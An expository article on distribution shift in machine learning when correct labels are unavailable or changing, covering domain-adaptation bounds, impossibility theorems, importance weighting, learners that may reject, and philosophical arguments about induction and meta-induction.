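# Distribution Shift When the Ground Truth Is Inaccessible or Unstable

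## What a test score assumes about the data a model will meet

Distribution shift is a difference between the data people use to build and test a machine-learning model and the data the model later meets in use. The model is a program that learns from examples. Its builders supply inputs, such as photographs, blood measurements or loan applications, each with a correct answer called a label. A training procedure then adjusts the program until its outputs mostly match the labels. The correct answers used to score the model's predictions are usually called the "ground truth". When the data shift, a model that passed its test can fail badly, and the usual remedy is to collect new cases from the new setting, label them and test again.

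That remedy needs stable labels that people can collect. For a distant galaxy, the climate of the deep past or next year's patients, nobody can collect the correct answers in time to use them. A spam filter's operators can collect labels easily, but spammers are rewriting their messages in the meantime. In both situations, an old test score may be most of the available evidence about the model's performance, so it matters what that score measures.

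### From a test set to an expected error

Developers test a model by splitting their labelled data in two, training it on one part and scoring it on the other. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace its rise to the late 1980s. After funding AI researchers who promised a lot and delivered little, DARPA, the US defence research agency, began to set concrete problems with public training data and to judge the results on data that competitors had not seen.

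A model's score on its training data is little evidence of how it will perform on new data. A program that stored every training photograph with its label would get all of them right but have to guess at any new one. Even a model that doesn't memorise its training set depends on which cases were in it, so its training error is generally a biased estimate of its error on the wider population (see "Generalization" in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*).

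Two quantities are in play. For a model f and a test set of n cases, each an input xᵢ with its label yᵢ, the empirical error is the average loss

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is, in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error, also called the risk, is the average the model would reach over endlessly many cases from the distribution that produced the test set:

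R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

Nobody can directly observe a model's expected performance on the data it will meet. A test score estimates it under three conditions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka spell out. The test data must be independent of the model, so the model can't have been trained on them. They must also be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that each case is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. Finally, there must be enough test data.

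The typical gap between the measured error rate and the true one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labeled test cases, so halving the gap takes four times as many labels. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates that about 10,000 test cases put the measured rate within one percentage point of the true one with 95% confidence. A more conservative bound, which holds exactly for finite samples, raises the figure to about 15,000. If twenty models each have a 5% risk of a misleading score on the same test set, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one score misleads is 64%. Researchers can also break the independence condition unintentionally if they adjust the next model after seeing the last one's score, because information from the test set then influences the design.

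Training usually relies on the same kind of average. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) selects the candidate model with the lowest average error on the training data, in the hope that its expected error will also be low. The resulting model uses any pattern in the inputs that correlates with the labels and lowers the training error, including patterns that exist only in that dataset.

The labelled data come from the source distribution, S, and the cases the model is used on come from the target distribution, T. Because every test case comes from S, the average error on the test set approaches R_S(f), the model's expected error on S, as the test set grows. Any conclusion about R_T(f), its expected error on T, requires an added premise about how T resembles S, however much test data from S is available.

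Spelda and Stritecky (2021), in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, place that premise with the people who deploy the model. On their account there are two inferences, one resting on the other. The model generalises from its training cases to new cases, and a human being predicts that the next environment will be enough like the test data for the model's generalisation to carry over. They call the human part a uniformity assumption. If it is false, the measured accuracy lapses, however carefully anyone measured it. (What could justify such a prediction is a version of the philosophical problem of induction.)

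An anecdote in Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* shows how easily people make this assumption without noticing. A startup wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. A held-out test would have given the same result, since its samples would have come from the same patients and students, not from the men who might one day take the blood test.

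### Kinds of shift

Any difference between S and T in the joint distribution of inputs and labels counts as distribution shift; "dataset shift" is another name for it. To sort the possibilities, it helps to split the joint distribution into factors, which can be done in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

Here p(x) is the frequency of each input, and p(y | x) is the probability of each label given the input. p(y) is the frequency of each label, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs that have a given label.

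In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same, as when a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs has to sort cartoons. In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer, or for the same answer with a different probability. Concept shift over time is called concept drift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a geographical example of concept shift, in which Americans in different regions have different names for the same soft drinks. It uses the term only when the definitions of the labels change, whereas *Distribution shift*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, uses it for any change in the mechanism that connects inputs to labels. The wider sense is more useful here because that mechanism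 can change while the definitions stay the same.

The kinds of shift overlap more than their names suggest. If 80% of people with an illness run a fever, 10% of people without it do, and 5% of the population is ill, then a person with a fever has about a 30% chance of having the illness. If the illness spreads to 20% of the population, that chance rises to 67%. This is label shift because the illness has the same symptoms as before, but it also changes the right inference from the same input.

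Actual shifts also come mixed. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, analyses a family in which the ratio of target to source probability splits into one factor for the input and one for the label:

p_T(x, y) / p_S(x, y) = h(x) · g(y).

Any such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the other way round. The ratio is defined only if every event with zero probability in S also has zero probability in T. For inputs, this condition is called overlap, and Tasche calls his general version of it rather strong.

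### Two groups and one classifier

Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of the cases in group A, such as photographs taken by day, and 30% of the cases in group B, such as photographs taken at night. If the test set is 90% A and 10% B, the measured error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. If the cases in use are 40% A and 60% B, the error there is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. This is a covariate shift, because p(x) has changed while the classifier and the label for each input have stayed the same. With 10,000 test cases, the margin of error on the 7.5% would be about half a percentage point. A larger test set with the same mix would narrow that margin but would not move the estimate toward 20%.

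A developer can correct this failure by weighting the two error rates by the groups' new shares, which is the idea behind reweighting. To do this, the developer must be able to tell the groups apart and know the new mix. The test data must also have included some cases from B, since otherwise B's 30% error rate could not have been measured, and both error rates must have stayed the same.

Suppose the inputs in use are exactly like those in the test, with the same 90/10 mix, but the correct label flips for a fifth of the cases in group A, regardless of whether the classifier used to get them right. Because there are only two possible labels, the 95% of flipped cases that the classifier used to get right are now wrong. The error on A is now 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23%.

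| Situation | Share of A | Share of B | Error on A | Error on B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 90% | 10% | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Use, with a new mix | 40% | 60% | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Use, with the old mix and changed labels | 90% | 10% | 23% | 30% | 23.7% |

A monitor that compares incoming data with the test data may well detect the second situation, because there are suddenly far more cases from B. It cannot detect the third, where each input occurs as often as it did in the test. The classifier's output depends only on the input, so its predictions and any confidence scores also occur with the same frequencies. Any statistic the monitor computes from these inputs and outputs will therefore have the same distribution in the third situation as in the first, and the monitor will raise the alarm equally often in both. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which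 every cat becomes a dog and every dog a cat while the pictures stay the same. For the classifier above, that would raise the error from 7.5% to 92.5%.

Tasche points out that even someone who knows the shift is factorizable cannot, without further constraints, work out from the target inputs alone which factorizable shift has taken place. But a hundred fresh labels from T would quickly expose the third situation, because they would reveal about 24 errors instead of the seven or eight expected from the test score.

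### Truth out of reach and truth that moves

Everything then depends on whether new labels are available and how long they stay accurate. Spelda and Stritecky distinguish between the two ways this can go wrong.

The first is inaccessible ground truth. They describe "elsewheres" in space and time, places and periods that nobody can observe directly. Radio telescopes and ice cores provide sparse, noisy traces of them, and many different reconstructions fit the same traces. A model selects among these reconstructions using patterns learned from data gathered here and now, or from simulations. A fixed correct answer exists, but nobody can look it up to compute the model's error. Predictions about the future are a milder case, because their labels eventually arrive. A model that predicts five-year survival cannot be fully scored for five years, during which its users act on its predictions.

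The second is unstable ground truth, which Spelda and Stritecky connect with "non-benign environments", where someone produces data in order to make the model fail. Labels may be plentiful and easy to get in these settings, but they go out of date because they describe past attacks. Assuming that no attacker will appear is naive, but if developers assume attackers without any limits, the test data may have nothing in common with what the model meets next. In practice, developers guess what their opponents can do and settle somewhere between these extremes.

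Hostility is too narrow a criterion, however. In the textbook's example, a lender uses a model to find that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default. With illustrative numbers, half the applicants wear Oxfords and default 10% of the time, and the other half wear sneakers and default 30% of the time. Once word gets round that Oxfords win loans, everyone wears them, and the default rate among people in Oxfords rises to 20%. No applicant set out to damage the model, and none became a better or worse risk, but shoes no longer predict who will repay. Similarly, when spammers adopt harmless-looking wording, their messages are still spam, but the wording no longer shows that a message is harmless. "Unstable ground truth" therefore has to cover changes in the relation between inputs and answers as well as changes in the answers themselves. Answers change when someone redefines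 the label, as psychiatrists do when they revise the criteria for a diagnosis.

The two troubles can also coincide. A loan takes years to go bad, and applicants change their shoes in a week.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth is a construction, because people decide what to observe, which instruments and categories to use, and who will apply the categories. In one of their examples, a model sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with an accuracy of 74%. Its developers then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes and trained a new classifier, which reached 92%. The right labelling depends on what a mission planner needs to know before choosing a landing site. Another example is a widely used dataset of mushrooms, whose compilers labelled species of unknown edibility as poisonous and didn't record which ones they were. A model's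 accuracy on that dataset therefore partly measures its agreement with a cautious decision made decades ago.

The word "correct" is therefore always relative to a labelling procedure, and a score carries over to T only if the procedure does too. Still, the paper's own material suggests that there is something beyond the labels to be right or wrong about. It describes a catalogue of Martian craters that counted a crater as fresh only if there were images of the spot from before and after the impact, and Högberg and colleagues remark that some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh". That remark makes sense only if a crater has an age regardless of its label. Where the earlier image is missing, a test can count a model's disagreements with the label but not its mistakes about the crater itself.

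## Theorems on learning from one distribution and predicting on another

Learning theorists have tried to work out which assumptions about how T resembles S are strong enough for a result on S to hold on T. Most of this work is in a setting called domain adaptation, where the developer has labelled cases from S and unlabelled cases from T, and wants a classifier with a low error on T. For example, a developer may be able to photograph a new place or collect this week's emails, but not get the correct labels in time.

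### A ceiling on the target error

The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the set of classifiers the developer is choosing from, such as all those that divide the inputs with a straight line. Then for every classifier f in H,

R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The first term on the right is the error on S, which an ordinary test estimates. The distance d measures how differently S and T spread their inputs, but it counts only differences that matter to H. Take any two classifiers in H and collect the inputs on which they disagree. S gives that collection one probability and T gives it another, and ½ d is the largest gap that any pair of classifiers can produce. The last term is the lowest joint error of any single classifier in H:

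λ = min [R_S(f) + R_T(f)] over all f in H.

To prove the bound, let f* be the classifier that achieves λ. If f gets a target case wrong, then either f* also gets it wrong or the two disagree, so R_T(f) is at most R_T(f*) plus the rate at which they disagree on T. By the definition of the distance, that rate is at most ½ d higher than the rate at which they disagree on S. They can disagree on S only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most R_S(f) + R_S(f*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because R_S(f*) + R_T(f*) is λ.

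The distance doesn't depend on labels, so it can be estimated from unlabelled samples, with an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, explain that training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs gives this estimate. If the best such classifier misclassifies 30% of each sample, the estimated distance is 2 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.3) = 0.8, which adds 0.4 to the ceiling. If it does no better than chance, the estimate is zero. A larger H can only raise the distance, because more pairs of classifiers could reveal a difference, and can only lower λ, because λ is the lowest joint error among all the classifiers in H.

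The ceiling can be far above the actual error. In the example of day and night photographs, night photographs made up 10% of the test set and 60% of the cases in use. If two classifiers in H disagree on exactly the night photographs, ½ d is 0.5. Adding the test error of 7.5% gives a ceiling of 57.5% plus λ, while the actual error in use was 20%.

A loose upper bound is still a guarantee if λ can be quantified. But λ includes an error rate on T, and Redko and colleagues note that quantifying it usually takes at least some target labels. In the example where the inputs stayed the same and a fifth of the daytime labels flipped, the distance is zero. The flipped cases are 18% of the total, and on each of them a classifier can match the old label or the new one but not both, so λ is at least 0.18. Assuming that λ is small means assuming that one classifier works well on both distributions, which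 is close to what Spelda and Stritecky mean by a uniformity assumption.

Even a few target labels can help a lot. Redko and colleagues describe an analysis of how best to mix source and target labels in training. By its formula, source data stop helping once the number of target labels reaches V/A². Here A is the whole penalty for the shift (½ d, λ and the sampling allowance), and V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of cases that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. If V is 10 and A is 0.2, source data stop helping at 250 target labels.

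### A thousand points on a line

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of how large λ can be when the inputs look almost the same. In a version with a thousand points, the points lie along a line and are numbered from left to right. The odd-numbered points make up T, and their correct label is 1. The even-numbered points make up S, and their correct label is 0. Each distribution gives its 500 points equal probability. H contains the threshold classifiers, which assign 1 to everything left of some cut-off and 0 to everything right of it.

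Two thresholds disagree only about the points between them. Because the points alternate, any stretch of the line holds at most one more point of one kind than of the other, so its probabilities under S and T differ by at most 1/500. The distance is therefore 2 × 0.002 = 0.004. A cut-off at the far left assigns 0 to every point, which gives a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. A cut-off just after the first target point also has no source error, and its target error is 499/500. Moving the cut-off further right misclassifies a source point before each additional target point it corrects, so the lowest joint error, λ, is 0.998. For the far-left cut-off, the bound on target error is the source error plus half the distance plus λ, or 0 + 0.002 + 0.998 = 1, which equals its actual target error.

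This counts as covariate shift, which requires each input to have the same label probabilities in S and in T, because no input occurs in both. The single rule "odd points are 1, even points are 0" labels every point correctly in both distributions.

Requiring overlap would not solve this problem, because, as Ben-David and colleagues point out, the missing points could each get a tiny probability without changing the outcome. Suppose the target points have a combined probability of one in a billion under S. Overlap now holds, but a developer with a million labelled source cases has only about a 0.1% chance of having seen even one of them. The same problem often arises with real inputs. Two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, and when the possible inputs vastly outnumber the samples, hardly any input appears in both the source and target samples. The two samples are then consistent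 with covariate shift whatever their labels. The covariate shift assumption is useful only together with another assumption, such as that similar inputs tend to have the same label, which the alternating points violate as badly as possible.

Now suppose the correct label of every target point is 0 instead of 1. The source labels and target inputs stay the same, so the developer's data are unchanged. But λ drops from 0.998 to 0, and the target error of the far-left cut-off drops from 1 to 0.

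### Why two of the three assumptions can fail

Ben-David and colleagues use this ambiguity to prove two theorems about three assumptions: covariate shift, a small distance between the input distributions, and a small λ. One theorem shows that covariate shift and a small distance together do not guarantee success on T, and the other shows the same for covariate shift and a small λ. In both cases they construct a source distribution and a set of target inputs such that, for every learning algorithm and every pair of sample sizes, some labelling of the target meets the two assumptions but makes the algorithm fail. With a probability of at least one half, the algorithm's target error is at least one half, which is no better than guessing at random between two labels.

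The proofs use two candidate labellings of the target, one with all 1s and one with all 0s on the inputs in question. Both are consistent with the source data. The algorithm receives the same data either way, so it can't determine which labelling is true. Any prediction that is right under one labelling is wrong under the other, so the algorithm's two error rates add up to 1, and at least one of them must be one half or more. More source labels or unlabelled target cases don't help. Any method that estimates a model's target error without target labels has the same limitation, since it would have to return the same estimate for both labellings.

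The bound shows that the remaining pair, a small distance and a small λ, is sufficient even for plain empirical risk minimisation on the source data. Since also assuming covariate shift adds nothing, Ben-David and colleagues conclude that this popular assumption is in a sense irrelevant to the worst-case guarantee.

These worst-case results show that a bad labelling exists for every algorithm, but not that bad labellings are common. The same paper says that domain adaptation works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. The theorems rule out a guarantee based on the weaker assumptions. Ben-David and colleagues want assumptions that an expert in the subject can judge, that mathematicians can state precisely, and that are strong enough to prove something. They think very few of the assumptions in use meet all three demands. The assumption that λ is small meets the last two.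 It is harder to see how an astronomer or a doctor would judge it, because it concerns the best classifier in a large set, most of which nobody has trained, at a place or time where nobody can score any of them.

### Reweighting the source data

When the shift really is a change of mix, there is a simple correction. Importance weighting gives each source case the weight

w(x) = T(x) / S(x),

the frequency of its input in the target divided by its frequency in the source. In the example with the photographs, daytime cases get a weight of 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 and night cases a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. The weighted error is

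0.9 × 0.44 × 5% + 0.1 × 6 × 30% = 2% + 18% = 20%,

which is the error in use.

The correction costs precision. If the test set has 1,000 cases, the 100 night photographs now determine 18 of the 20 percentage points. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 3,778, so n_eff is about 265. This rule of thumb uses only the weights. A direct calculation of the variance gives about 210, because the errors vary more in the group with the large weight. If night photographs had been 1% of the test set, their weight would have been 60 and the effective sample size about 28. Ben-David and colleagues object to weighting methods partly because keeping the variance down can take unrealistically large samples.

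If the test set had no night photographs, their weight would be 0.6 divided by zero. The developer could still calculate that daytime cases contribute 0.4 × 5% = 2 percentage points to the error in use, but night cases could contribute anywhere from 0 to 60 points, so the total error could be anywhere from 2% to 62%. A program that rescales the remaining weights to average 1 without warning would report only the daytime error rate of 5%.

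Developers can also apply the weights during training, so that the classifier is fitted mainly to the kinds of input it will be used on. Ben-David and colleagues construct a pair of tasks, one where this corrects the classifier and one where it makes it fail. With numbers chosen for convenience, the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their label is 1 up to 0.7, then 0 up to 0.9, then 1 again. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold on the source data is at 0.7. It assigns 1 below that point and 0 above it, so it is wrong only on the last tenth and has a source error of 10%. Reweighting gives the source cases in the last tenth a weight of 10 and the others a weight of zero. All the cases that still count are then labelled 1, so the learner moves the threshold to the far right.

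Reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1 and raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0, even though the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both tasks.

The second task isn't a covariate shift, because inputs in the last tenth have one label in S and another in T. The paper fixes this in the proof of one of its theorems by interleaving source and target points within the last tenth, as on the line of a thousand points. The exact weights T(x)/S(x) then don't exist, since no input occurs in both S and T. But instead of computing exact weights, the reweighting method that the paper examines uses weights that make the two samples similar over whole intervals, so it treats neighbouring points as equivalent. Whether they are equivalent again depends on the target labels.

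Other methods change the inputs instead of the weights, by training a network to produce features on which source and target look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample to the hope that this, together with a low source error, is enough. It is easy to see how the approach can go wrong. If a network learns features that match cartoon cats with photographed dogs and cartoon dogs with photographed cats, it can bring the distance to zero and keep the source error at zero while misclassifying every cartoon. The mismatch has moved into λ, where nobody can see it without labelled cartoons. (Invariant risk minimisation is a different technique, which compares several labelled source datasets.)

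### No free lunch, and the price of guarantees

David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem, published in 1996, is an earlier and more general limit. If every possible labelling of the inputs is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same average error on inputs that were not in the training set. For example, with three unseen inputs and two possible labels, there are eight labellings. Whatever an algorithm predicts, one labelling makes all three predictions right, three make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right. Every algorithm, including one that guesses at random, therefore averages 1.5 correct predictions out of 3.

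The theorem's weak point is its premise that all labellings are equally likely. If they were, the labels of past cases would carry no information about new ones, and nobody would expect learning to work. The theorem therefore shows that an algorithm that does better than chance on new inputs does so because its assumptions match the actual labels, not that learning fails in the real world. A developer can check for that match with held-out labels when the distribution is fixed, but not on T when the truth is out of reach. The impossibility theorems are more troubling in one respect, since they don't average over all labellings, however implausible. They require only two, both consistent with assumptions that practitioners regularly make.

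Stronger assumptions do make learning possible, but sometimes only with enormous samples. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study a situation that looks almost too easy. H contains just two classifiers, one that always answers 1 and one that always answers 0, and the learner knows that one of them is perfect on T. Covariate shift holds, the distance between the input distributions is zero, and every input is at least half as frequent in S as in T, so no importance weight exceeds 2. A single labelled target case would settle the matter. Without one, according to the version of the theorem that Redko and colleagues give, the source and target samples must together contain at least

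√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

cases, where |X| is the number of possible inputs, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. For black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels, with ε and δ both at 10%, that comes to about 870 trillion.

Suppose that T covers an arbitrary half of all possible images, all with the same label, and that S covers every image, with the opposite label on the other half. The source sample is then an even mixture of 0s and 1s, and a learner can infer the target's label only if some labelled source image also appears in the target sample. As in the birthday problem, such overlaps become likely only when the sample sizes approach the square root of the number of possible images. The correct importance weights are 2 on T's half and 0 on the other, but computing them requires knowing which half each image belongs to. That was easy with the photographs,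 because anyone can tell day from night, but here the halves are arbitrary.

Smoothness helps, but the number of cases needed can still be very large. Suppose the inputs are points in a cube with sides of length 1, and inputs with different labels are always at least half a unit apart. By another theorem in the survey, the minimum total is then about 46,000 cases in 20 dimensions and more than 10²³ in 100 dimensions, for the same ε and δ.

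The 2012 paper also shows that, under suitable assumptions, most of the large sample can consist of unlabelled target cases, which are often easy to collect. The learner then needs only as many labelled source cases as in ordinary learning. The method divides the input space into small boxes, discards every source case whose box contains no target case, and trains on the rest. It requires that target labels not change within a short distance, that H contain a classifier that respects the same margin, and that S give enough probability to the regions that T occupies. This might help a researcher with a vast archive of unlabelled observations, but someone predicting next year's cases has no unlabelled sample from that year.

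### Learners that may refuse

The impossibility theorems apply to algorithms that must always return a classifier. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, a paper first released in 2023, drop that requirement. Their learner receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, as before, and then either accepts and returns a classifier or rejects and returns nothing. It has to satisfy two conditions, each with high probability:

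- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier has a low error on T.
- Completeness: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the learner accepts.

The second condition excludes a learner that rejects every input. No assumption about the target inputs is necessary, because the learner can reject the ones it can't handle.

One way to build such a learner is to compare moments, which are averages of the inputs, of their squares and of their products up to some degree. If a moment of the target sample is too far from its source counterpart, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the source labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its classifier. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, two polynomials that are close on S are also close on T. The technique covers classifiers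 that suitable polynomials can bound closely from above and below, including decision trees and classifiers with flat boundaries.

Another way uses the classifiers that the source data have not ruled out. Suppose the correct boundary is flat and passes through a known centre. The source data narrow down its direction until all the remaining candidates agree except in a thin wedge. The learner then counts how many target inputs fall in the wedge. If few do, every remaining candidate gives nearly the same answers on T, so the learner can safely return any of them. If many do, it rejects.

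Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the distance d in the older bound, but Klivans and colleagues point out that all known algorithms for computing it take exponential time, even for flat boundaries. Their own procedures are faster for several standard types of classifier, provided the source inputs follow a known, convenient distribution such as a Gaussian. For convex regions, however, any learner of this kind, even though it is allowed to refuse, needs time exponential in the number of input dimensions, whereas ordinary learning without shift needs time exponential in roughly the square root of that number.

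The certificate still depends on λ. In the simplest version, Klivans and colleagues assume that some classifier in H is right on both S and T, so λ is zero and the certified target error is at most ε. Without that assumption, the certified error is at most a constant times λ, plus ε, and they prove that no learner of this kind can improve on this dependence on λ by more than a constant factor. In the earlier example, where the photographs' labels flipped but the inputs stayed the same, the completeness condition requires the learner to accept almost every time. The certificate is still true, because λ is at least 0.18, but a user who assumed λ was near zero would take it to mean that the classifier is accurate on T. If every label flipped, the learner would accept just as often, even though λ would be 1 and the certificate would guarantee nothing.

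A rejection can be just as hard to interpret, because the definition requires acceptance only when the two input distributions are identical. A learner may therefore reject a target that differs in some harmless way. Inputs from a distant galaxy or a past climate will almost certainly differ from the training data, so a rejection there is weak evidence that the model would have been inaccurate.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extend the approach from classification to predicting numbers, and to neural networks, in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*. If their learner accepts, its root-mean-square error on T is at most the lowest error that any network of the chosen type achieves on S, plus λ, plus ε. The learner runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, if the source inputs are bounded and well behaved. For deeper networks, the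 proven time limits grow steeply with depth. The guarantee places no conditions on the target inputs, but it requires a limit on how large the target labels can get, at least on average. They prove that some such limit is unavoidable, because inputs too rare to appear in any sample could otherwise have labels large enough to dominate the average error. A developer who has only target inputs cannot check this limit or λ, and so must take both on trust.

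## Philosophical arguments about relying on a model when the truth cannot be checked

Users who have neither a theorem nor fresh labels still have to decide whether to rely on a model. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can show in advance that such a model is reliable, and that a user can show at most that it is the best choice on the record so far. How well that justifies relying on the model depends on what the record contains.

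### Predictions about cases and about settings

Their argument starts from two standard forms of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Suppose that r% of the Fs observed so far have been Gs. The conclusion of an inductive prediction is that the next F will be a G with a probability of about r%, while that of an inductive generalisation is that about r% of all Fs are Gs.

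A test score supports an inference of this kind, with cases as the Fs and correctly predicted cases as the Gs. If a model got 92.5% of its test cases right, its users expect it to get about 92.5% of further cases right. People make a uniformity assumption of the same form when they deploy the model. Its Fs are settings in which someone might use a model, and its Gs are the settings that turned out to resemble the training and test data. Spelda and Stritecky's central proposition is that the model's percentage holds beyond the test set only if the human percentage, the share of settings that resemble the data, holds too.

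Suppose a hospital group has installed the model in ten hospitals, and its accuracy matched the test in eight of them. The managers might put the chance of a match at an eleventh hospital at 80%. If there is no match, the test score gives no information about the accuracy there, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall expected accuracy at the eleventh hospital is therefore between 74% (0.8 × 92.5%) and 94% (74% + 20%). A larger test set would make the test accuracy of 92.5% more precise, but not the 80%, which is estimated from only ten hospitals.

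The proposition is too strong if it is about the score itself, because a score can stay the same in a new setting by luck, for instance if the new setting has more of one kind of hard case and fewer of another. It is more plausible as a claim about justification, that users with no reason to expect the two settings to be similar have no reason to expect the old score to hold, even if it does.

### Hume's problem and the i.i.d. assumption

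David Hume's eighteenth-century argument about induction implies that nothing could justify the managers' 80%. The eleventh hospital could be unlike the first ten without contradiction, so logic alone can't rule that out. Experience can rule it out only if past cases are a guide to new ones, which is the assumption that needs justifying. Defending induction by its past success is therefore circular, and the same kind of circular argument can support the opposite policy. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, repeats Wesley Salmon's point about "counter-induction", the policy of expecting the opposite of what has happened so far. Counter-induction has failed in the past, so anyone who reasons counter-inductively should expect it to succeed from now on.

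Statistical learning theory does not solve the problem of induction, because its precise margins of error depend on the assumption that cases are i.i.d. That assumption has to cover the target cases, which nobody has observed yet. Anyone who supports it by pointing out that past cases looked i.i.d. is again generalising from the past.

A weaker assumption, called exchangeability, has the same problem. Cases are exchangeable if the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on its order. Two draws without replacement from an urn of three red balls and two blue ones aren't independent, but they are exchangeable, because red then blue has the same probability (3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3) as blue then red (2/5 × 3/4 = 0.3). If target cases are exchangeable with test cases, any target case could equally well have been in the test set, so the test error is a fair estimate of the error on target cases.

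Spelda and Stritecky connect exchangeability with invariant risk minimisation, which trains on labelled data from several environments and is meant to keep only the relations between inputs and labels that hold in all of them. A model trained on pictures of cows in meadows, on beaches and in barns should learn to ignore the grass. Instead of assuming that the next setting is just like the last, people who deploy the model have to assume that future settings will stay within the range of variation already observed, which is still a generalisation about settings nobody has seen. Calling the surviving relation causal doesn't justify this assumption, since Hume's argument applies equally to the expectation that a cause will go on having its usual effect.

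The developer can't tell from the data whether the cases will stay exchangeable either, because, as in the impossibility theorems, two different worlds can produce the same dataset. The same data could come from a world where the cases stay exchangeable forever or from one where every label flips at midnight, after the developer has stopped collecting.

Hume's problem, however, applies to a distant galaxy, next week's email and tomorrow's sunrise, so it can't explain why the galaxy is a harder case than the email. The email is easier because someone who wrongly assumes that it will resemble this week's will find out in a week.

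*Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi, 2025) discusses a more local account by the philosopher John Norton. On Norton's "material theory", a good induction depends on facts about its subject matter. Marie Curie could infer the crystalline form of radium chloride from that of barium chloride without a long series of successes, because she could rely on a background principle about crystals. By the same reasoning, the hospital managers should care less about the count of eight out of ten than about whether the eleventh hospital has the same scanners and admits the same kinds of patients. Norton doesn't offer this as an answer to Hume, since the background facts need support too, but it gives the managers something they can investigate.

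### Choosing methods by their record

Spelda and Stritecky propose giving up on proving reliability and aiming for optimality instead. As Schurz uses the terms, a method is reliable if its success exceeds some threshold that is better than chance, and optimal if no available alternative does better, even if every available method is bad.

In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach argued that ordinary induction is optimal because it will find stable frequencies if events have them, and no method will succeed if they don't. The second claim is false. In a sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last, the share of 1s swings between about one third and two thirds forever, yet anyone who knows the rule can predict every term. A clairvoyant, if one existed, could do the same without knowing the rule.

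Schurz's remedy is meta-induction, or applying induction to prediction methods instead of events. The user records how well each method has predicted and gives more weight to the successful ones. For example, if a clairvoyant keeps being right, the user ends up following the clairvoyant. The user needs to see each method's predictions and past scores but doesn't have to understand how it works, so the idea is convenient for opaque models.

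Copying whichever method has the best record so far can fail completely. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg explains why with an example of two methods, one that always predicts 1 and one that always predicts 0. If an adversary chooses each event so that the method with the better record is wrong, a forecaster who copies that method is wrong every time, even though one of the two methods must be right at least half the time.

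The solution is to hedge. Suppose there are m methods, and each prediction earns a score between 0 and 1. After n rounds, method i has a total score Aᵢ, and its weight is

wᵢ = exp(η · Aᵢ), with η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)).

The strategy's next prediction is the weighted average of all the methods' predictions. If two weather models have total scores of 80 and 70 after 100 rounds, η is about 0.234, and the better model's weight is exp(0.234 × 10) ≈ 10.4 times the other's, or 91% of the total. If the better model gives a 90% chance of rain and the other gives 30%, the strategy predicts about 85%. After 10,000 rounds with the same average scores, the weaker model would have less than one ten-billionth of the weight.

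Let the success rate be the average score per round. Spelda and Stritecky quote the following bound on how far the strategy can lag behind:

(best method's success rate) − (strategy's success rate) ≤ 1.78 · √(ln m / n).

Schurz's later paper rounds the constant to 1.77. With ten methods, the gap is at most 0.27 after 100 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. With a thousand methods, the limit after 10,000 rounds rises only to 0.047.

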